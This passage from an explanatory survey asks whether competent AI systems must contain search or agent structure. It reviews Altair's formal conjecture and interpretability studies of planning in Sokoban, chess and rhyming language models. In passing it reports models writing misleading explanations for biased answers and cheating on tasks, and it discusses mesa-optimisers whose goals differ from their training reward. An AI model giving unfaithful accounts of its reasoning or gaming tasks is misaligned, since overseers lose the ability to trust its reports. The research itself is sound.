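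Sokoban, a puzzle that researchers often use to study planning, shows why a lower bound would be hard to prove. The player must push boxes onto targets in a grid and cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, which means roughly that a fast method for solving every level, however large, would give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but proving it would settle whether the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ, one of the central open questions in complexity theory.

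We could still conclude little about a trained network from such a proof. It would concern the hardest levels as the grid grows without limit, whereas a network plays on a small grid and can do well by solving most of the levels it meets. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* similarly notes that if we allow arbitrary enough environments, we can "prove" that learning is impossible because it would take exponentially many examples. Real environments have helpful structure, such as a limit on how fast information travels, and this structure may allow shortcuts that a worst-case proof ignores.

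Some lower bounds are easy to prove for restricted kinds of network. If each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, a wall 30 squares away can't affect the agent's choice until at least 30 layers later. But proving that a task requires a lot of computation doesn't show that the computation is search. A weather simulation also requires a lot of computation, and it doesn't look for a way to reach a goal. To show that a task requires search, a theorem would need a definition of search that applies to any mechanism, and a proof that every equally efficient mechanism meets it.

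### Search in one pass and search in writing

For language models, it also matters where the search would happen. A language model produces text one token (about a short word) at a time, passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *implicit* planning, in which the model represents its plan in its hidden activations, from *explicit* planning, in which it writes the plan out. The paper cites an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system taking constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own.

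That argument is a good reason to doubt that a single pass contains a long search, although it doesn't rule out a short one. It is much weaker when the model writes down its reasoning. A model can write out a route, notice that a door on it is locked, and go back to try another. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the total computation grows with the length of the text. The whole process can therefore be a search even if no single pass contains one. Anyone stating a theorem about search has to specify whether the "system" is the network alone or the network together with the text it writes.

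Written reasoning is easier to inspect, but it doesn't always produce the answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a biased prompt pushed models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote an explanation that supported it. This suggests that the models had settled on the answer before explaining it. Text that looks like a search may therefore be a justification. Researchers can test for this by altering an intermediate step and checking whether the conclusion changes.

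### Planning inside Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence of search inside a trained network comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose network, a design called DRC, has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The agent learned from 250 million steps of play. It was *model-free*, meaning that its developers gave it only rewards, without a predictive model or a planning procedure.

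The researchers trained simple probes on the agent's activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it could move.

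To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations so that its plan followed the long route. In levels where the routes were for the agent, the edits made it walk the long way 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of the same size. In levels where the routes were for a box, the edits made the agent push it the long way 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the plan that the probes detect.

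*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC agent. The agent's memory has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of these channels store parts of a plan. For instance, a high number for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

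The network plans in local steps. It first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, turning when the path can't continue straight. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it so that another path can replace it. If two paths leave the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

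When the researchers wiped the 59 plan channels at each step, so that they could no longer carry information forward, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels wiped only partly explains the difference, because wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%. The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

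This is search in the ordinary sense, since the agent builds candidate plans, rejects some and acts on the rest. It fits the definition in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* less well. The agent accepts a wide range of levels but only one kind of goal, getting boxes onto targets. It also has no separate predictive model, because the weights that extend a path by one square also encode where a push moves a box. So even in the best-understood example, the search is not the isolated part that the definition requires.

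Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They also found a small difference between what the agent pursues and what its training rewarded. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the plan channels don't record path length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, unlike the one that sent Langosco's agent past the coin.

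### Look-ahead in chess networks

Chess engines usually combine a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the engine Leela Chess Zero without its search program. The network processes a position once and outputs a move, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is over 2600. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has only one winning first move.

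The researchers tested whether the network's choice of first move depends on the move it will make after the opponent's reply. They made a small change to each position, then copied the network's activations for one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the square where the later move would land reduced the network's preference for the right first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. Copying the most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect. A probe could also read the later move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

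Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead because they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which is "what one might call *search*". Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that had two good lines. Damaging the information about the squares in one line often led the network to choose the other, so it seems to consider both. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the probe read that move much less reliably than earlier ones.

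However, the look-ahead relied on different components depending on which pieces landed on the same squares and whether checkmate was near, rather than on one general procedure. One component was very important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less important in other positions. This is some evidence against the assumption that a compact system will handle all its problems with a single shared search.

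Look-ahead can also find the right move without determining what the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The look-ahead worked much as usual, but the last layers replaced bold moves, often sacrifices, with safer ones. When the researchers weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

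The network was not trained to be this cautious. It learned to match the moves that a search program had explored most, and when the researchers ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its exploration went to the right move. The override is presumably a habit that works well in ordinary games. This matters for a necessity theorem because a system can contain a search process that doesn't control its choices, and so can score poorly despite containing one.

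*Grandmaster-level chess without search*, a 2024 paper by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, describes another strong network. They trained it on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and it plays without a separate search program. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network itself may have learned to look ahead, as Leela's did, because the two are similar in design and strength. Its strength therefore doesn't show that a network can play strong chess without any search. Leela's network learned by imitating the results of a search, and it might have learned only to recognise good moves, but it also learned some look-ahead. Knowing how a network was trained and how well it plays is therefore not enough to tell whether it looks ahead or only recognises good moves.

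### Planning rhymes

There is evidence that a language model can plan ahead, even though planning is less obviously useful for producing the next token than for playing Sokoban or chess. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features or adding one for a different word changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

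The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. The model compared hunger to a starving animal when "rabbit" was in place, and wrote about a powerful habit when it wasn't. The feature is therefore close to a goal representation. The evidence for search is weaker. The model had two candidate endings available, but the experiment doesn't show a process that could accept other kinds of goal and return plans for them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

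Later studies disagree about how common this is. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in each rhyme and added it at a single position. This changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, and often changed the earlier words of the line too. In a separate test, they showed each model a second line it had written, without the first line or the last word. Every model filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words already favoured that rhyme. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in small models.

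Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a more cautious conclusion from three families of models. They could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three, and more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped those activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition of planning, in which a representation must cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models met this definition in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" was coming. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

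Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best for each model, which could be the last word of the first line. Changing the model's representation of that word could change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't start computing the rhyme until the end of the second line. Their test with the missing word avoids this problem, although a shared topic might also help a model predict the ending. Together, the studies show that some models prepare for a word several tokens ahead. They don't show that writing good couplets requires this, since some of the tested models rhymed without relying on an early plan.

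### The shallow-circuits view

Some people doubt that language models contain much search. They argued in March 2026 that a language model is an enormous collection of shallow circuits, each a short computation that handles a certain kind of situation. The circuits share the same neurons, and training selects them to work well together, so that one can use text that another has produced. In each pass, the model uses fairly superficial features of the text to select suitable circuits. On this view, capable behaviour doesn't require anything like an agent inside the model.

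The evidence for this view is mostly impressions from watching models work. When they fail at a hard problem, they seem to try one strategy after another, and rarely use the details of a failure to build a better plan. When they cheat on a task, the cheating looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme. These impressions are worth taking seriously, but a system that tries strategies in turn and checks each one is already doing a crude search.

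Critics replied that people can reason even though they also have small short-term memories and rely mostly on habits. They also disputed the claim that a model can carry only about ten bits from one token to the next, roughly what the token itself contains. Later passes can also read the hidden activations from earlier passes, so a decision made early in one pass can guide a later pass without appearing in the text. The view's defenders conceded that long written reasoning adds a lot of computation and that they hadn't worked out what follows from this.

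The most serious problem with using this view as an argument against search is that shallow parts can together produce a deep process. In the Sokoban agent, each path-extending weight does something trivial, like continuing a path by one square, and anyone who studied the weights one at a time might call them heuristics. The agent searches by applying them repeatedly, while obstacles erase the paths that fail. A language model that writes thousands of tokens has many more opportunities for repetition, so even if the view is right about single passes, it could be wrong about the system as a whole.

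### From some networks to all networks

The experiments on Sokoban and chess show that ordinary training can produce planning that nobody built in. They are good evidence that planning is useful, but they can't establish that every competent system plans.

Removal experiments can easily mislead here because they show how one mechanism works, not whether another could do the same job. The Sokoban agent solves far fewer levels when researchers wipe its plan channels, so that agent needs planning to do well. Deleting the look-ahead from the planner in the counter game would likewise ruin its play, but the remainder program would still win without looking ahead.

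The networks that researchers have studied are also far from a random sample. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of mechanism in four more agents, but all five share a design in which information spreads from square to square, which suits path-finding unusually well. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network of a different type and in a second game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. These choices are sensible for testing whether networks can plan, but they may make planning look more common than it is.

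Even if every competent network examined used search, the cause might be the training process and not the task. Training adjusts a network in small steps, and may reach a search process more easily than another mechanism that performs equally well. Finding search in every network would still be a valuable result about trained models, and it would support a selection theorem. But building one network of similar size and speed that solves as many levels without forming any plans would be enough to refute the claim that Sokoban requires search.

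## A formal statement of the conjecture

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which Alex Altair published in April 2024, is the most developed attempt to state precisely enough to prove that every competent system contains search, or any other part of an agent. Altair had led a six-person team on the question, but the project was too short for them to find and prove a theorem, so Altair described the form that one might take.

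### The pieces of the scheme

In Altair's setting, a program and an environment take turns. The environment produces an observation, the program updates its internal state and outputs an action, and the action changes the state of the environment. The scheme adds five things:

- A *class of environments*. It has to be varied, because otherwise a simple rule can do well, as wall-following does in mazes without loops.
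- A *class of programs*. Altair calls them policies, but the class specifies their mechanisms too.
- A measure of *performance* across all the environments after t turns. The shortfall from ideal performance is δ.
- A limit, n, on each program's *description length*.
- A *degree of agent structure*, from 0 to 1. An ideal agent, with a world model, a planning module and a representation of values, scores 1. A lookup table perhaps scores 0.

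The hoped-for theorem supplies a function ε such that every program with a length of at most n and a shortfall of at most δ after t turns satisfies

degree of agent structure ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

For example, suppose ε were 0.2 for a million turns, a shortfall of 0.01 and a length of a billion bits. Then any program within those limits would have a degree of agent structure of at least 0.8. If ε always equalled 1, the inequality would hold but guarantee nothing, so the theorem also needs ε to fall to zero as the program runs longer and comes closer to ideal performance.

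This statement is a template, and nobody could prove or refute it as it stands. It specifies that structure is a number between 0 and 1, but not how to calculate that number for a given program. Altair writes that it is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its objects have only type signatures. Dovetail, the research group that Altair leads, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture".

### What a length limit excludes

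Altair includes the length limit because otherwise a lookup table with no agent structure could perform as well as any good program, and no performance requirement could push ε below 1.

But the table would be huge. Suppose a robot makes one of 4 possible observations at each step. To choose its twentieth action from all twenty observations, it needs a table with 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) rows. If there are only two actions, each row can be a single bit, and the table takes up about 137 gigabytes. The largest language models are bigger than that, but five more steps would make the table 1,024 times as big.

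These figures are maximums. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) shows that an agent whose actions depend only on its last k observations never needs more than |O|^k internal states, where |O| is the number of possible observations. It may need fewer, because some sequences may never matter. A robot that never randomises, in a building where nothing happens by chance, sees only one sequence, so 20 rows are enough for 20 steps, and 20,000 rows are enough for a thousand such buildings. A length limit therefore excludes tables only if the environments produce very many different histories.

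In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood calculated the smallest possible size of a table that stores both its inputs and its outputs. If it has m entries in total, and a share pᵢ of them are the string i, then even with the best compression it needs at least

m × Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) bits.

Harwood's example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to any string. If every input and output is different, the formula becomes m log₂ m, which reaches a million when m is about 63,000. Once the program has answered about 31,500 inputs correctly, it can't be a table of this kind.

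Tables of actions are harder to rule out, because agents often choose from only a few actions. If the rows are in a known order, the table needn't store the inputs. With two actions, it then needs one bit per row, so a million-bit program has room for almost a million rows. Harwood therefore advises testers to choose inputs whose correct outputs are as varied as possible.

### Short programs that are neither tables nor agents

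Excluding tables still leaves many short programs that are nothing like agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests for AI agents, describes *reactive* architectures, which respond to each stimulus with a fixed rule and have no internal representation of the environment. An example is the delivery robot that takes the lift whenever its parcel is fragile.

Tracy (2024), a member of Altair's team, discusses a less clear-cut case in *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* A program must bring a number to a target by pressing two buttons. One button raises the number and the other lowers it, but which is which varies between environments. The program has to press one and record whether the number rises or falls. After that it can follow a simple rule of pressing the button that raises the number whenever the number is below the target.

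This program fits in a few lines and performs almost perfectly in every version of the task. Its degree of agent structure is unclear, because it stores a target and one fact about how its environment works but never compares plans. A measure that gave equal credit for Altair's three components might score it at two thirds, while a measure that required all three would score it at zero. Whether the theorem is true could depend on which measure is used.

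The measure of structure also has to handle the many programs that mix methods. To square the last digit of a whole number, a program could calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as computing the function, since the program works for every whole number without growing. Another system might store a thousand situations with a good response to each, and copy the response from whichever situation most resembles the present one.

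It should also give the same score to two programs that use the same method but are written differently. Tracy suggests translating programs into a formal language in which every version of quicksort becomes the same program, but warns that there may be no program that can do this translation, and that the result could be tautological if the translation is designed to give the desired answer.

Altair could exclude these programs by choosing environments where every simple rule fails, but a theorem about those environments might not apply to the ones developers train models in. *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) argues that real activities have a lot of useful structure, and that studying it leads to simpler theories of the machinery an agent needs.

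### Length against running time

A length limit favours search, including brute-force search, because a program that has a model of its environment needs only a few more lines of code to try every plan and pick the best. But with 10 actions to choose from at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion plans, and a program that tries a million per second would take eleven and a half days to choose one. Altair's scheme doesn't penalise this delay, because t counts turns, not the computation within each turn.

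*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) argues more generally that if an environment has a short description, its best sequence of actions must have one too, since "the best sequence for this environment" is itself a description. The paper adds that this no longer holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. Levin's Kt, for example, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

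By this measure, trying a trillion plans adds about 40 bits. Storing a single 12-step plan also takes about 40 bits, so for one problem, brute force has no advantage over storing the answer. For a thousand unrelated problems, the stored plans take 40,000 bits, while search still needs the length of its code plus about 40 bits for the running time of each run. But Kt gives little weight to time, since doubling the running time adds only one bit. A robot that has to act within a second can't use the trillion-plan search, however many problems it would solve.

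Programmers often use storage to save time. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay that discusses giant lookup tables, gives the example of a program that multiplies numbers between 1 and 100. It can calculate each product when needed or store all 10,000 in advance. Stored shortcuts are therefore better under a strict time limit, while search is better when the program must be short.

A theorem about real systems would have to limit both. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) provides a suitable framework. It treats an agent as a program on a particular machine, which can run only certain programs and execute only a finite number of instructions per time step. If the program hasn't reached a decision in time, the machine may do nothing or repeat its last action. The brute-force planner would spend most of its time standing still, so its performance would suffer.

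Trained networks tend to have a lot of storage but little time to compute. A language model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 trillion bits to describe, but it uses each parameter only about once per token. A single pass should therefore favour stored shortcuts, as the shallow-circuits view would predict. Reusing parameters leaves more room for search. A language model reuses them over thousands of tokens of written reasoning, and a Sokoban agent reuses them at every square of the board.

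This comparison is rough. The number of parameters gives only an upper limit on description length, since a network may be highly compressible. Training may also be more likely to produce some mechanisms than others that are equally short and fast.

### Weak points in the statement

Description length depends on the language, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of behaviour. If a language had a one-letter command for a particular giant table, that table would pass any length limit. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* examines a similar problem for simplicity priors, which assign higher probability to shorter programs. The choice of machine that interprets the programs can make a given outcome almost certain or almost impossible.

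The shortest descriptions of a program in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. That constant makes little difference for very long programs, but it can determine which programs fit under a particular length limit. The natural description of a neural network is its list of parameters. These descriptions are the same length for all networks with the same architecture, whether a network contains a search process or as much of a lookup table as will fit. The limit still rules out larger tables, but it doesn't distinguish between the remaining networks.

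The scheme also risks circularity. The length limit must be high enough to allow an ideal agent, since otherwise there might be no good performers left. Altair presumes that the definition of structure will make the program with the most agent structure an ideal performer, at least in the long run. But if "agent" just means "ideal performer", part of the conclusion is true by definition. Structure therefore has to be defined without reference to performance, for example by whether one component can be replaced without changing the others, as the satnav's route finder can. It would then have to be proved that programs with this structure perform well and that programs without it do not.

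If the environments include everything that a computer could simulate, the usual candidate for the ideal agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so the ideal agent may not have a program length.

If the class of environments is infinite, they can't all have equal weight in the performance score. Altair suggests giving more weight to environments with short descriptions. Suppose the simplest has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. The first ten then make up 99.9% of the total. If performance in each environment runs from 0 to 1, a program that has a special rule for each of those ten and can't handle any others falls short of the ideal score by at most 0.001. Nearly ideal performance may therefore require very little generality.

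Whether the conjecture holds can also depend on which limit is taken. Let δ be the average shortfall allowed per turn. A table that is perfect for 20 turns and useless afterwards has no shortfall at t = 20, so lowering δ will never exclude it, but running it for longer will. A simple rule that always loses 5% of the ideal score passes at δ = 0.1 however long it runs, but fails once δ drops below 0.05. Altair offers two versions of the theorem, one in which only the running time increases and one in which only δ decreases. If the class of programs includes both examples, and neither has any agent structure, the rule refutes the first version and the table refutes the second.

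Tightening both requirements together excludes both examples, but the outcome can still depend on how fast each one tightens. Suppose a program acquires habits by trial and error, without making any predictions, and its average shortfall after t turns is 1/√t. After 10,000 turns, the shortfall is 0.01. If the allowed shortfall shrinks as 1/t, it is 0.0001 by then, and the program fails. If it shrinks as 1/t^(1/4), it is still 0.1, and the program passes then and at every later turn. Altair acknowledges that the joint limit may fail to exist for this kind of reason.

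Even if the limit exists, it may be of no practical use. Both 1/t and 1/log₁₀ t fall to zero as t grows, but guaranteeing a degree of agent structure of 0.9 would take ten turns if ε were 1/t and ten billion if it were 1/log₁₀ t. Testers need the function itself, like the error bound that Richens and colleagues give for predictive models, which can be calculated for any depth of goal.

### Other forms of the theorem

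Altair lists four alternatives to the limit statement. One is that every program with above-average performance has some agent structure. This seems too strong, because most programs are useless, and in some environments a fixed action such as "always open the vents" would beat the average. Another is that only the program with agent structure performs optimally. The remainder program is a counterexample in the counter game, so this could hold only for richer environments. Agent structure might also be formally undecidable, so that no procedure could determine it for every program. A theorem might still guarantee a minimum amount of agent structure, since proving a lower bound doesn't require measuring each program exactly.

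The remaining alternative is that good performers contain a model of their environment. Richens et al. and Cifuentes have since proved versions of this. Their theorems don't require a length limit because they also cover lookup tables.

Altair also considers making the task harder by requiring control over increasingly distant parts of the world, as Wentworth's description of the problem suggests. This would need a definition of distance for each environment. Distance also isn't the same as difficulty, as the spreading virus example showed. The requirement would favour planning only if reaching distant targets involved obstacles that vary from case to case.

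The most productive variant so far replaces the length limit with *robustness*. As the class of environments grows, any finite table eventually runs out of rows, but a program with agent structure may be able to handle the new cases.

### A theorem about robust programs

Progress on the scheme was slow at first. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Altair reports that four fellows had done about 1,000 hours of paid research and produced explanatory posts and two posts with small original results, but no papers. A later fellow, Winter Cross, proved a robustness theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, and was due to present it in February 2026, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*.

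Cross's environment grows in layers, with new states and goals added around the old ones. A program's performance is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of goal and starting state, and its robustness is how fast that sum grows. Cross gives each lookup table a default action for any input it doesn't list. As the environment grows, the number of combinations in the table stays fixed, and the program repeats its default action for all the others. In the long run, the table is therefore no more robust than a constant policy that always takes that action, so any program more robust than every constant policy can't be a table.

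To draw a conclusion about the mechanism, Cross assumes that the program is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one character at a time and chooses its action according to the state it ends in. If the machine isn't a table, there must be at least two actions that it gives in response to infinitely many inputs each. Some of those inputs have more characters than the machine has states, so it must revisit a state while reading them. The machine must therefore contain loops on the way to each of these actions.

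This theorem does let us infer something about mechanism from performance, and it needs no particular limit on length. It also applies to programs that are far from competent. Suppose the number of combinations grows as N² and the best constant policy succeeds on about N of them. A program that succeeds on N^1.5 combinations meets the condition, even though it succeeds only 1% of the time when N is 10,000.

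It guarantees correspondingly little structure. The remainder program from the counter game can run on an automaton with four states in a ring. The automaton moves one state around the ring for each counter in the pile, and the state it ends in determines the move. The ring supplies the loops for every action, so this program has the structure that Cross's theorem requires, even though it does no planning. Cross acknowledges that this structure is a long way from what would make a policy an agent.

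Cross reports that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have an unlimited but restricted memory, and proposes extending it to Turing machines, which can run any program. Loops would be much less informative there, because any finite program that responds to every part of an unlimited input has to reuse some of its instructions. Cross also proposes making stronger assumptions about the environment, in the hope that robustness would then require something that works like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

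## Many mechanisms with equal performance

Cross could prove that sufficiently robust automata contain loops because no automaton without loops can maintain its performance as the inputs grow. A similar theorem about search, goals or utilities would have to rule out every other way of performing equally well. This is hard because there are general methods for changing a mechanism without changing its behaviour.

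A performance condition, such as regret below 0.05, depends only on the policy. If one mechanism meets the condition, so does every other mechanism with the same policy. A theorem that good performance requires an internal structure, such as a goal, search or a utility, must hold for all of them, so a single competent mechanism without that structure refutes it. The theorems about predictive models avoid this problem because their conclusion is also about the policy. Claims about mechanisms don't avoid it, because many mechanisms can produce the same policy, just as many reward functions fit one policy. The crudest counterexample is a giant lookup table, which a length limit can exclude, but other counterexamples are much smaller.

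### Planning without a stored model

Flint's comment about mixing modelling with planning included an algorithm that does so. Suppose a robot has to decide how early to leave for an appointment, and its penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between the time it allows and the time the trip takes. Its three models of the trip predict 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Given its records of past trips, the models have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. An ordinary planner works out these weights, stores them, and then calculates the best plan, which is to allow 22 minutes, the weighted average of the predictions.

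Flint's algorithm stores only its current plan, say 15 minutes. At each step it draws a few models at random and checks how well each one fits the records. For each model, it moves the plan towards the time that would be best if that model were true, with larger moves for models that fit better. It then discards the models. At 22 minutes the moves cancel out on average, so if the steps gradually shrink, the robot ends up with the same plan as the ordinary planner. But the algorithm never stores its overall beliefs about the trip.

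This is a problem for any theorem which concludes that competent agents have a separate, stored model, but less of a problem for weaker conclusions. The algorithm uses models without storing them, and improving a plan step by step is a kind of search. Its choices also still reflect the evidence, so the predictive-model theorems can apply to it.

The algorithm needs extra computation to do this. The ordinary planner compares each model with the records once, while Flint's algorithm repeats the comparison every time it draws one. If only one model in a million fits the records, the algorithm wastes nearly all of its steps.

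### Replacing loops with layers

Another recipe removes the loops from a neural network. A *recurrent* network feeds some of its activations back into itself, while a *feedforward* network passes information through its layers in one direction. Feedforward networks can match the input-output behaviour of any recurrent network as closely as one likes, although they often need many more neurons. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) apply this result to some theories of consciousness, which imply that feedforward systems are never conscious and that systems with feedback are. They conclude that behavioural experiments can't support these theories, because a system without feedback could produce the same results.

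The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied makes three passes through three layers to choose each move. An engineer could replace those passes with nine layers, using copies of the original weights, and get the same move. The agent also carries activations over from one move to the next, so a feedforward version of its first 20 moves would need 180 layers.

A theorem that competent networks must contain loops would therefore be false for tasks of limited length. Cross's theorem still holds because its inputs grow without limit, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few. Unfolding also preserves search, because the copied layers still build and reject paths, but in successive layers instead of repeated passes. A sensible definition of search shouldn't depend on whether the steps reuse the same components.

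A feedforward network can also match a recurrent one without being an unfolded copy of it. Doerig and colleagues note that one team trained a feedforward network to superhuman performance on Atari video games, and another team later matched it with a recurrent network. Neither network was a copy of the other, so they could differ in more than layout.

Doerig and colleagues also assume that researchers can't treat brain activity as an indicator of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to explain how brain activity gives rise to consciousness. People looking for search in a trained network don't have this problem, because they can define search and then examine the activations. So although unfolding limits what can be proved from behaviour, researchers could still find search by experiment.

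### Trained networks that do the same task

An engineer can build these counterexamples, but ordinary training might never produce them. For a while, results on modular addition seemed to show that training does produce quite different mechanisms for one task. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with 12 hours, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers had found networks that seemed to treat each number as an angle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) reported that other networks use a different method. The method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the component that controls how information from the two numbers is combined.

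The "Pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line between 1 and 7. Each of the other sums has its own line, and the lines cut the clock into slices. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of the method in parallel.

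Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined the two kinds of network, including trained ones that Zhong and colleagues had published, by looking at whole groups of related neurons instead of one neuron at a time. In a supposed Clock network, over 99% of the variation within a group fitted on a flat disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that both kinds of network learn the same algorithm, and that the Clock method is possible but doesn't arise naturally in practice. But in a network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or mixing them, the activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

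Even these networks may share a more general method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the sets. Different networks do this with different neurons, much as two programs can run the same search procedure but store their lists differently. Whether training found one mechanism or several therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

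In another experiment, the difference is harder to remove by describing the networks more generally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The other had the same architecture but started with random weights, and the researchers used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce error, to train it to copy the picture.

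In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network just distorts the picture. The researchers also looked for order in combinations of the trained network's neurons and still found a patchwork.

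Kumar and colleagues describe this as a toy domain and don't claim that breeding is a better way to make networks. But one counterexample, even in a toy domain, is enough to refute a claim about every mechanism. The two networks have the same outputs and the same architecture, so no condition on performance, number of neurons or speed can distinguish them. A network can draw a symmetric skull without representing the symmetry anywhere before the output. The difference could still matter in practice, because further training changes the weights, and the bred network can be changed much more easily into one that draws a different skull.

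They suspect that language models contain similar patchworks. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It seems to have used different mechanisms for the same sum. Newer models rarely make mistakes this obvious, but as the skull shows, that doesn't prove the patchwork has gone.

### One network with many explanations

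Even in a single network, the mechanism can be unclear. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be written as many formulas, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Explaining the network requires identifying which formula it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

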